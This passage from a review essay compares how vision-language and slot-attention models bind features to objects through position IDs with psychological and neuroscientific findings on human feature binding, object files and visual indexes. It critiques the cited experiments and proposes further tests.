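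Cui and colleagues then trained linear probes on the vision encoder's output tokens, before the language model had processed them. The probes classified tokens as belonging to the first, second or third object with almost perfect accuracy. When applied to the background, they labelled it in vertical strips, so patches above or below the left-hand object were also classified as "first". Cui and colleagues take this to mean that the background carries information about the order of the objects.

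However, plain coordinates would produce the same strips. The objects in their computer-drawn images were always spaced the same way, so a probe could learn to label everything in the left third of the image "first". A better test would start the rows at different places, so the same column would sometimes contain the first object and sometimes the second.

Cui and colleagues conclude from further experiments that the spatial signal comes mainly from the vision encoder, and that the language model adds to it mostly when the signal is degraded or missing. Strengthening the signal in all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on COCO photographs. These findings seem to conflict with the claim by Assouel and colleagues that position IDs are local to an object's patches, but they are compatible with the result of the key-swapping edit, which shows only that changing those patches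 is enough to redirect the model. The edit doesn't show that the background lacks the same information, or in which part of the model the information arose.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) goes a step further and argues that spatial IDs arise in any such model that has position encodings. The informal proof assumes that each patch vector is roughly a sum of a content part and a position part:

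patch vector ≈ *s* + *Pψ*

Here *s* describes the content, *ψ* describes the place, and *P* is a fixed matrix. Attention applies further fixed matrices to the patches it collects, so the result contains a term *Mψ*, where *M* is the same matrix for every object. Averaging over many objects cancels the content and leaves this term.

The argument explains why averaging yields an ID that doesn't depend on content, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the ID, which is what patching tests. It is also incomplete for the Qwen models. If the ID were just *Mψ*, the central object in the 3 by 3 grid would have the same ID whichever block it belonged to, but at the last token its ID depends on the block. The image tokens may hold absolute coordinates that the language model later turns into a relative position or a rank.

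### When objects share features

Vision-language models make more binding errors, such as giving one object's colour to another, when the objects in an image resemble each other. If the model has to use an object's features to find its position, features shared with other objects should make that position harder to find.

In the first version of their study, Assouel and colleagues tested this with 16 objects in a 4 by 4 grid. The objects had nine possible colours and nine possible shapes in one condition, and only four of each in the other. Position was represented less clearly in the second condition, both in the caption's descriptions and at the last token. They then replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with the average vector from first-condition images in which the missing object was in the same place.

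| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, with the replaced vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 by 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Better position information recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This is causal evidence that poor position IDs contribute to the errors, but the replacement vector also contains the location of the correct answer, which would probably help on any hard image. A useful control would make the same edit on images with distinct objects. If accuracy there also rose by 11 points from 0.79, the edit would provide little evidence about shared features in particular.

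Accuracy reaches only 0.70, so the model still names the wrong object in 30% of cases even though it now has a vector that points to the right place. The average may be too imprecise to pick out one of 16 places, or the model may go wrong after it has chosen the place. The images with shared features also contain every combination of four colours and four shapes, so the model could in principle work out the missing object from the caption alone, but it evidently didn't do so reliably.

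The later version repeats the experiment on four models, this time replacing the output of the heads that select the target. The last column shows the share of the gap between the two conditions that this replacement closes.

| Model | Distinct objects (%) | Shared features (%) | With better position IDs (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
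| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |

The edit helps every model but closes at most half of the gap. Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of position IDs cause binding errors, but the figures support only the claim that they cause some of these errors. The small gain for LLaVA-1.5 7B may be due to the replacement IDs, since this model's IDs are probably imprecise even when the objects are distinct.

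In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) investigated where the interference arises. They first measured how Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents single coloured letters. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had intermediate similarity. If the model had a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, a red L would be no more similar to a red T than to a green T. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the one expected if the model reuses its codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the one expected from separate codes.

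They then asked the model to find one letter among 50, for example a green T. About a third of the other letters shared the target's colour, a third its shape, and a third neither. The model attended mainly to the letters that shared a feature with the target. Searching by features therefore directs the model to several places at once, which fits the finding that position IDs are less precise in images of similar objects.

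### Writing the position down

Some models can write an object's coordinates in their answer, which is called pointing. Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point, counts objects by listing the coordinates of each one before it gives the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied whether the model's internal attention follows these written coordinates, although its training does not directly require this.

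For each listed object, the researchers computed the centre of the model's attention on the image and compared it with the coordinates in the text. The two matched most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and this effect also peaked in layer 19. They traced the effect to a small set of attention heads in that layer, which they call search heads.

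When the same edit made the model jump ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and left out the objects in between. When the edit sent it back to an earlier object, it went on to objects it had not yet listed instead of starting again from that point. The model must therefore have some record of its progress. This may simply be the list of coordinates it has already written, which remains available to it as text.

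To see whether pointing prevents binding errors, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to point to each object, describe it and then answer. Both copies learned to find a single target among 50 letters almost perfectly. When the test images contained up to 50 copies of the target, which should make the task easier, only the pointing copy remained accurate. It also attended much less to letters that only resembled the target.

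The counting results are less informative. After training on images with at most 10 objects, the direct copy scored 0% on images with 11 to 15. But no correct answer in training was above 10, so it may have learned to avoid such answers even if it could tell the objects apart.

As controls, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained further copies of the model to write dots in place of coordinates, or to describe each object before giving its coordinates. The copies that wrote the coordinates immediately before the description did best, so extra steps alone don't explain the benefit. An explicit location helps the model retrieve the right features, much as a position ID does internally.

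### When location is not enough

In all these images, location alone is enough to identify an object. The experiments separate position from colour and shape, but not from an identity marker for the object, because any marker that a model assigned by location would have passed the same tests. Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs with the pointers of visual indexing theory, a psychological account of how people keep track of objects. Those pointers stay with an object when it moves, but the experiments don't show that position IDs do.

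*Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) extended the method to video with sound. Each of four animals stands in a different quadrant of the picture and says the name of a country. When asked who said "Japan", the models studied first represent when the word occurred, for example as the fourth utterance. They then convert this into a place, such as the upper right, and retrieve "tiger" from there. When the researchers swapped the order of two utterances, or the places of two animals, and copied the resulting vectors into another run, the effects were as expected.

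The models here index sounds by time and sights by place, so they don't depend on location for everything. They seem to use whatever dimension keeps the items apart. The study considers only questions that the models answered correctly, and the prompt already gives the other three pairs because the models do badly without this help. The animals also never change places, so the result doesn't show whether the models track an object's identity when it moves.

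A fairly simple next test would use objects that share a centre, such as a blue ring around a red disc. If a position ID stands for an object's centre, the ring and disc would have the same ID, and the model should confuse their colours more often than when they lie side by side. If it doesn't, the ID must also reflect the objects' extent, or the model must have another way to tell them apart. Objects that partly overlap would be harder still, since a single patch may belong to both and its token would have to carry two IDs.

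For moving objects, researchers could use the two videos that end with the same frame, one in which the identical red cars swap places and one in which they stay still. They could average the keys of the left-hand car in the last frame over many videos of each kind. If the averages are the same, the keys mark only the car's current place. If they differ, the keys also contain information about the car's history. Researchers could then add the difference to the keys in a new video to test whether the model uses it to follow the car.

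## How human vision binds features to objects

People who watch two identical red cars swap places can say afterwards which one started on the left. Psychologists have long asked how the visual system does this. On one account, an object's features are bound together because they share a location. On others, the visual system tracks the object itself, and location is another property that can change. Locatello and colleagues took their comparison of slots with object files from this literature, so human experiments are a natural place to check it.

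### Location as the glue

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system first registers simple features, such as colours and orientations, across the whole scene at once. It registers colours separately from shapes, so at this stage nothing links a red car's colour to its shape. Attention, which Treisman and Gelade call the "glue", then moves from one location to the next and joins the features at each into an object.

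In one experiment, participants looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Every other letter shared the target's colour or its shape, so only the combination identified it. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, which Treisman and Gelade took to mean that people scan about one letter every 60 milliseconds. When the target was any blue letter or any S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained a target.

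If people check letters one by one and stop at the target, they check about half of them when the target is there and all of them when it isn't. As letters are added, search time should then rise half as fast on cards with a target as on cards without one, and the measured ratio was 0.43.

Slow search suggests that combining features takes effort, but it doesn't show that location is what combines them. Two further experiments test the role of location more directly. Participants briefly saw two rows of six coloured letters, then reported which of two possible targets was there and where it was. In the feature condition, the target was either an H or an orange letter. In the conjunction condition, it was a pink X or a blue O among pink Os and blue Xs. The table shows how often participants named the right target, grouped by how accurately they reported its location. Guessing would be right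 50% of the time.

| Experiment and target | Right place (%) | One place off (%) | Further off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, conjunction | 93.0 | 72.3 | 50.0 |
| First, feature | 89.7 | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| Second, conjunction | 84.0 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| Second, feature | 97.9 | 92.5 | 74.8 |

In the first experiment, participants needed to view conjunctions for 414 milliseconds, but features for only 65, to keep accuracy near 80% in both conditions. The second experiment used equal viewing times, averaging 117 milliseconds, and found the same pattern.

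People who badly misplaced a conjunction, such as a pink X, were guessing what it was. When people badly misplaced a single feature, Treisman and Gelade estimate that they had still perceived it on about 40% of those trials. So a person can know that there is something orange without knowing where, but apparently can't know that the X is pink without at least a rough idea of where it is. The single-feature result resembles the finding that DINOv2-Small labels categories about as well after losing most of its position information.

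The table doesn't establish that location comes first, though, because it would look the same if attention selected whole objects instead of places. In that case, a participant who selected the pink X would get both its features and its location, and one who missed it would get neither.

Treisman and Gelade offer another argument that attention selects by location. People find it much harder to report the red letters in a red and blue display when the colours alternate in a checkerboard pattern than when each colour has its own region. If attention could select all the red letters directly by colour, their arrangement shouldn't matter.

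They also list what the theory leaves out, including how people deal with overlapping objects and how they register the relationships that distinguish otherwise identical ones. We would learn the most about slots from these two cases.

### Illusory conjunctions

If features stay separate until attention joins them, people should sometimes see combinations that aren't there. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tried to produce such errors in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. In the best-known version, participants saw four coloured shapes and two black digits for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of random dots that wiped out any afterimage. They had to report the digits, which drew attention away from the shapes, and also what they had seen at each shape's location. On 18% of trials, they reported a shape that combined features of two different shapes.

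People who are merely unsure of what they saw should also report colours that weren't in the display. Wrong combinations outnumbered these invented features only when attention was loaded in this way. But *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?* points out that the two conditions also differed in how long the display lasted, how sure participants were of where to look, and how soon they reported. The delay in reporting is a particular worry because Treisman and Gelade accept that features can separate again in memory. Some of these errors may therefore be failures to remember a combination that the person saw correctly.

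When people swap features between objects, the usual explanation is that attention spreads over several items and mixes their features. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) presents new evidence that this explanation needs revising. Other findings also suggest that binding depends on more than location. People swap features more often between items of similar colours, even when they identify the colours themselves almost perfectly. In one experiment, the errors disappeared when people were told to expect a carrot, a lake and a tyre instead of an orange triangle, a blue oval and a black ring. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* (Vul, Rieth and colleagues, 2019) concludes from the pattern of errors that people bind the features of complex objects at more than one level, which a single location tag is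 too simple to explain.

A similar error can occur when a slot's attention covers a red square and a blue circle equally, because adding up their features discards the information about which colour goes with which shape. *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* suggests that people also bind features accurately when their spotlight of attention is small and make more errors when it is large.

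### Losing the sense of place

Patients with Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal lobes, can have great difficulty seeing more than one object at a time. In *Feature binding, attention and object perception*, Treisman (1998) treats this deficit as evidence about how the healthy brain binds features.

The most studied patient, RM, looked at simple pairs such as a blue O and a red T. On 23% of trials he reported a red O or a blue T, even when he could look for as long as ten seconds. He also did badly at a second task, described in the review *A world unglued*, in which he had to read a word in coloured letters and ignore another in white. He had great difficulty saying where things were, on the screen or relative to each other.

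Feature integration theory predicts this, because somebody who can't direct attention to a location can't join the features there. But parietal damage affects both attention and spatial awareness, so RM's errors could come from either. He also seems to have bound some features without knowing it. Wojciulik and Kanwisher ran the task with coloured words in *Implicit but not explicit feature binding in a Balint's patient*, and found that the combination of word and colour affected his responses although he couldn't report it.

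Another patient, GK, had damage to both parietal lobes and could still combine separate elements into shapes. *The Importance of Being Relevant* cites his case as the original evidence for a two-stage account, in which the visual system first assembles form and then uses a different process to attach colour and other surface features. Humphreys likewise argues, in *Feature confirmation in object perception*, that feature integration takes several forms. If so, location may matter much more for deciding which object is red than for deciding which edges belong to one outline. Vision transformers show some sign of the same division, since intact outlines helped the IsSameObject probe even when the objects were identical and close together.

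*The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* discusses a patient who ignored one side of space. The experimenters measured how a distractor's colour and position affected his responses to a target. In healthy people, the effect of the colour depends on the distractor's position, which happens only if they perceive the colour and position as belonging to one object. On the patient's neglected side, the two effects were independent and added together. His brain had apparently registered both features but treated them as if they came from different objects.

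The patient's behaviour suggests that the brain did not represent a red thing on the left. A probe of the patient's neural activity might still have decoded both properties perfectly and led an experimenter to conclude otherwise.

### A record that follows the object

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992), in *The Reviewing of Object Files*, describe a temporary record for each object in view, called an object file. The visual system opens a file when an object appears, adds what it learns about the object, and updates the file as the object moves or changes. The file stays attached to its object mainly through continuity in space and time. In their example, onlookers call Superman first a bird and then a plane, but they are referring to the same object throughout.

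To test this, they showed people empty frames, such as a square and a triangle. A letter appeared briefly in each, say a K in the square and an M in the triangle. The letters vanished and the frames moved to new places. Then one letter appeared in one frame, and the participant had to name it as fast as possible. People named the K faster when it appeared in the square than in the triangle, typically by tens of milliseconds.

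This difference is called the object-specific preview benefit. The participant has seen a K equally recently in both cases, so recency alone can't explain the benefit. Location can't explain it either, because the square has moved away from where the K first appeared. Some information about the K must therefore have moved with the square.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against records tied to a fixed place, but not against records that contain a place. The visual system has to match each frame now on the screen to an earlier one, and the obvious way to do that is to track each frame's changing position. Slots that a model passes from one video frame to the next work in much the same way and depend on the same kind of matching.

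The benefit is also small and indirect. It shows that a frame's history can slightly speed up a response, but the visual system may still store most of its information about letters elsewhere.

### Pointing without describing

Zenon Pylyshyn objected to the idea that people pick out objects by their descriptions. If a shelf holds a row of identical soup cans, no description of how a can looks will single out one of them. An object can also change any or all of its visible properties and still be the same object.

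Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has around five indexes, which he compared to fingers resting on things in the scene. A finger on a moving object doesn't convey the object's colour or shape, but it shows where to look for them. Because the finger stays on the object as it moves, the visual system can also tell that it is the same object as a moment ago.

The best evidence comes from multiple-object tracking, a task Pylyshyn and Storm introduced in 1988. A typical display has up to ten identical objects. Up to five briefly flash or change colour to mark them as targets, then look like the rest again. All the objects move randomly for 7 to 15 seconds, and the participant then points out the targets. People do this well. Someone who picked five of ten objects at random would get 2.5 targets right on average, and all five right about once in 252 attempts.

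The objects look the same and keep moving, so participants can't track the targets by appearance or by a list of starting positions. Participants can even follow targets that change direction while hidden behind something. Slot models such as SlotContrast usually lose an object that stays hidden for more than a second.

Tracking does not, however, prove that indexes have no content. A system could pass most of these tests by storing each target's latest coordinates and updating them at every moment to match the nearest object. Pylyshyn's more specific argument is against a single spotlight of attention that moves quickly between targets. It does not establish whether the indexes that replace the spotlight are bare pointers or small records of position.

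Burkell and Pylyshyn (1997) give the pointer idea some independent support. Participants searched a display of 15 items for a target, which was always one of three items that appeared later than the others. Finding the target in the full display would have required checking a combination of features, but sometimes a single feature distinguished it from the other two late items. Participants were faster in those cases, so they must have been searching mainly among the three. The distance between the three items made no difference, which is easier to explain with three pointers than with a single spotlight of attention.

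### Two objects in one place

There is plenty of evidence that people attend to objects as well as places. Egly, Driver and Rafal (1994) flashed a cue at one end of a rectangle, with a second rectangle beside it. People then detected a target faster at the other end of the cued rectangle than at an equally distant point on the second rectangle. Distance can't explain this difference, but location still might, because attention could spread from the cue over all the places the rectangle covers.

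Results with overlapping objects are harder to explain if vision binds features by location alone. Duncan (1984) showed people a box with a line drawn through it. They could report two properties of the same object more accurately than one property of each, although the box and the line were in almost the same place.

In *Tracking an object through feature space*, Blaser, Pylyshyn and Holcombe (2000) put two striped patches directly on top of each other and gradually changed the colour, orientation and stripe width of both. Participants could still follow one of them. The patches shared a location and their features kept changing, so participants couldn't use location or a fixed description to tell them apart and had to rely on the continuity of the changes.

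I know of no slot model that has been tested this way, but the equations suggest that one would perform poorly. Each patch token has one value vector, which would encode a mixture of both striped patterns. If every token contains the same mixture, the weighted mean is that mixture whatever the weights are, so both slots receive the same update. A later part of the network would have to separate the patterns using what each slot already held.

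Location is also ambiguous. The Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event* includes the criticism that feature integration theory does not address the question "What space?" The image of a parked car moves across the retina whenever we move our eyes, so a system that binds features by retinal location has to bind them again after each movement, while one that uses locations in the world first has to work them out. The position IDs in vision-language models raise the same problem, since in the Qwen models they depend more on an object's place among the other objects than on its place in the image.

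Location still matters. Patient DF has damage to the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects, on both sides of her brain. She shifts attention between locations normally but doesn't show the usual advantage for staying within one object. Together with Balint's syndrome, her case suggests that selecting locations and selecting objects depend on partly different brain areas, though one patient is weak evidence.

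### Position in the brain's object areas

Textbooks often divide the visual system into one pathway for recognising things and another for locating or acting on them. If the two were fully separate, the recognition pathway would encode an object's kind without its position.

The visual system doesn't cleanly separate an object's identity from its position. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons in monkeys looking at objects on varied backgrounds. Linear decoders could read an object's position better from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the recognition pathway, than from V4, an earlier area. The same was true of size and several other properties that don't affect what the object is.

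So the brain area most associated with an object's kind also carries information about its position. Spies and colleagues could likewise read both from the slots they probed. As with the slots, finding position in this area doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses it, since the rest of the brain could get position from somewhere else.

The result also doesn't explain how the brain matches each position with the right shape when several objects are in view. An influential proposal was that neurons coding features of the same object fire in synchrony. Roelfsema (2023) rejects this in *Solving the Binding Problem*. He argues that these neurons instead fire more strongly, and that this enhancement spreads through connections between neurons coding features that tend to go together.

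Much of the evidence comes from monkeys that had to follow one of two curves with their attention. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, each respond to a small part of the image. Neurons responding to parts of the followed curve began to fire more strongly than those responding to parts of the other curve. This increase appeared later at points further along the curve, as if it were travelling down it.

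The extra firing only labels a neuron's feature as part of the attended object, and it would be the same for any object. Which neurons fire more indicates the object's position, since each responds to a particular part of the scene. This pattern of extra firing resembles a slot's attention weights more than the slot itself. In Roelfsema's scheme, an unattended object has no label, and two objects labeled at the same time would merge. The brain therefore has to process objects more or less one at a time, whereas Slot Attention builds all its slots at once.

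### What the theories predict for slots

None of these theories is about slots, so the table below is an extrapolation. It lists what we would expect if slots worked the way each theory describes.

| Theory | Probe for position | Object moves | Two identical objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature integration | Succeeds, at least roughly, because attention to the place formed the object | Attention has to join the features again at the new place | The two places keep them apart, but the theory leaves open what happens when they move |
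| Object files | Succeeds, and gives the current position | The same record follows the object and gets a new position | Two records, which stay with their own objects if these swap places in view |
| Visual indexes | The index holds no description, but it leads to the object and so to its position | The index stays on the object | Two indexes, which also survive a swap |

All of these accounts allow position to be read out at some stage, so successfully probing for position hardly distinguishes between them. Tests with moving objects are more informative, especially when the objects are identical.

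SPACE comes closest to binding features purely by location, because it assigns each slot to a grid cell. An object that moves into another cell gets a new slot, much as attention would have to bind the object's features again at the new location. Slots trained with a context-free decoder resemble an object file at a single moment, since they hold an object's features together with its position, which goes out of date unless the slot is updated.

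The frozen slots of Sabri and colleagues fit none of the rows, because their decoder finds objects by description. Pylyshyn argued against this idea, and it fails where he said it would, on the identical soup cans. People probably also use appearance to find objects when they can, but they don't depend on it.

iSEE comes nearest to an object file, since it keeps a hidden object's appearance and updates its position separately.

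Assouel and colleagues compare the position IDs of vision-language models to visual indexes, but I think feature integration is the better match so far. The models first select a location and then retrieve the features there, which is the order Treisman and Gelade proposed for conjunctions. The evidence for the models is also better than Treisman and Gelade's in one respect, because swapping the position IDs changes the model's answer, whereas the human experiments mostly show that errors of location and identity occur together. For the comparison with visual indexes to hold, a position ID would have to stay with an object as it moved.

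### Where the comparison breaks down

A slot stores content about an object, while an index, if Pylyshyn is right, stores none and only gives the visual system access to the object so that it can be inspected again. This difference affects how we interpret experiments. If we erased the colour from a slot, a decoder with no other input could not recover it, but a person with an index on the object could look at it again.

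An index can preserve which object is which without describing an object's position or identity, so asking which of the two it encodes is slightly the wrong question. In a slot model, the closest equivalents to an index are the slot's attention weights and its number. Neither is in the slot vector, so a probe of the vector would miss both.

This suggests a test for video models. Researchers could take a video of two identical cars, swap the contents of their slots halfway through, and see which car each slot follows afterwards. If the cars switch slot numbers, the contents determine what a slot follows, as a description would. If each car keeps its slot number, something outside the contents is acting as the pointer. I expect the first result with most current designs, because attention in the next frame starts from the slots' contents.

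Human vision and slot models also have different limits. People can track about five objects, and searching for a combination of features takes them tens of milliseconds per item. A slot model has as many slots as its designers give it, and it uses the same number of rounds for one object as for seven. If a model with five slots loses track of a sixth object, it resembles human tracking only because its designers happened to choose five slots.

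### Comparing models with people directly

Most of these parallels rest on separate experiments, but Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) gave people and models the same task in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*. Participants saw a photograph with two dots on it and judged whether both were on the same object.

In the models, attention spreads through the features of a vision transformer, starting at the patch under one dot and moving step by step to patches with similar features. If the second dot is on the same object, attention should reach it fairly quickly. The course of this spread is used to predict how long people take to answer. Models built on self-supervised transformers predicted human reaction times better than models built on convolutional networks and better than simple baselines, although they were not trained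 on the task or given object labels.

The idea is close to Roelfsema's, but it uses similarity between patches instead of connections between neurons. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that similar patch features support grouping by object. They also note that attention in the brain is probably recurrent, meaning that the same neurons exchange signals repeatedly, whereas a transformer processes an image in a single pass. Adeli and colleagues therefore had to add the spread of attention themselves.

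Distance complicates the result, as it did for the IsSameObject probe. People are slower when the dots are further apart, and a process that moves from patch to patch also needs more steps to cover a longer distance. A model can therefore predict some of the variation in reaction times without representing objects, so it should be judged by how much it improves on the baselines.

I'd also want to see the test repeated with pairs of similar objects. When distance doesn't help tell them apart, token similarity in DINOv2 barely separates two objects of the same category. If the two dots are on different but neighbouring zebras, attention that spreads by similarity may well spread from one zebra to the other. People might be slower, but they would rarely get it wrong given enough time.

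The clearest comparison for persistent identity is *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (Linsley, Malik and colleagues, 2021), which tested how well people and networks could follow one object among identical moving ones. People learned the task easily and coped when its details changed, while leading networks struggled. The paper's own recurrent network, modelled on brain circuits for tracking motion, came close to human performance and made many of the same decisions. It isn't a slot model, but the task would be a good test of one because every object looks the same, so a slot that contained only appearance would fail.
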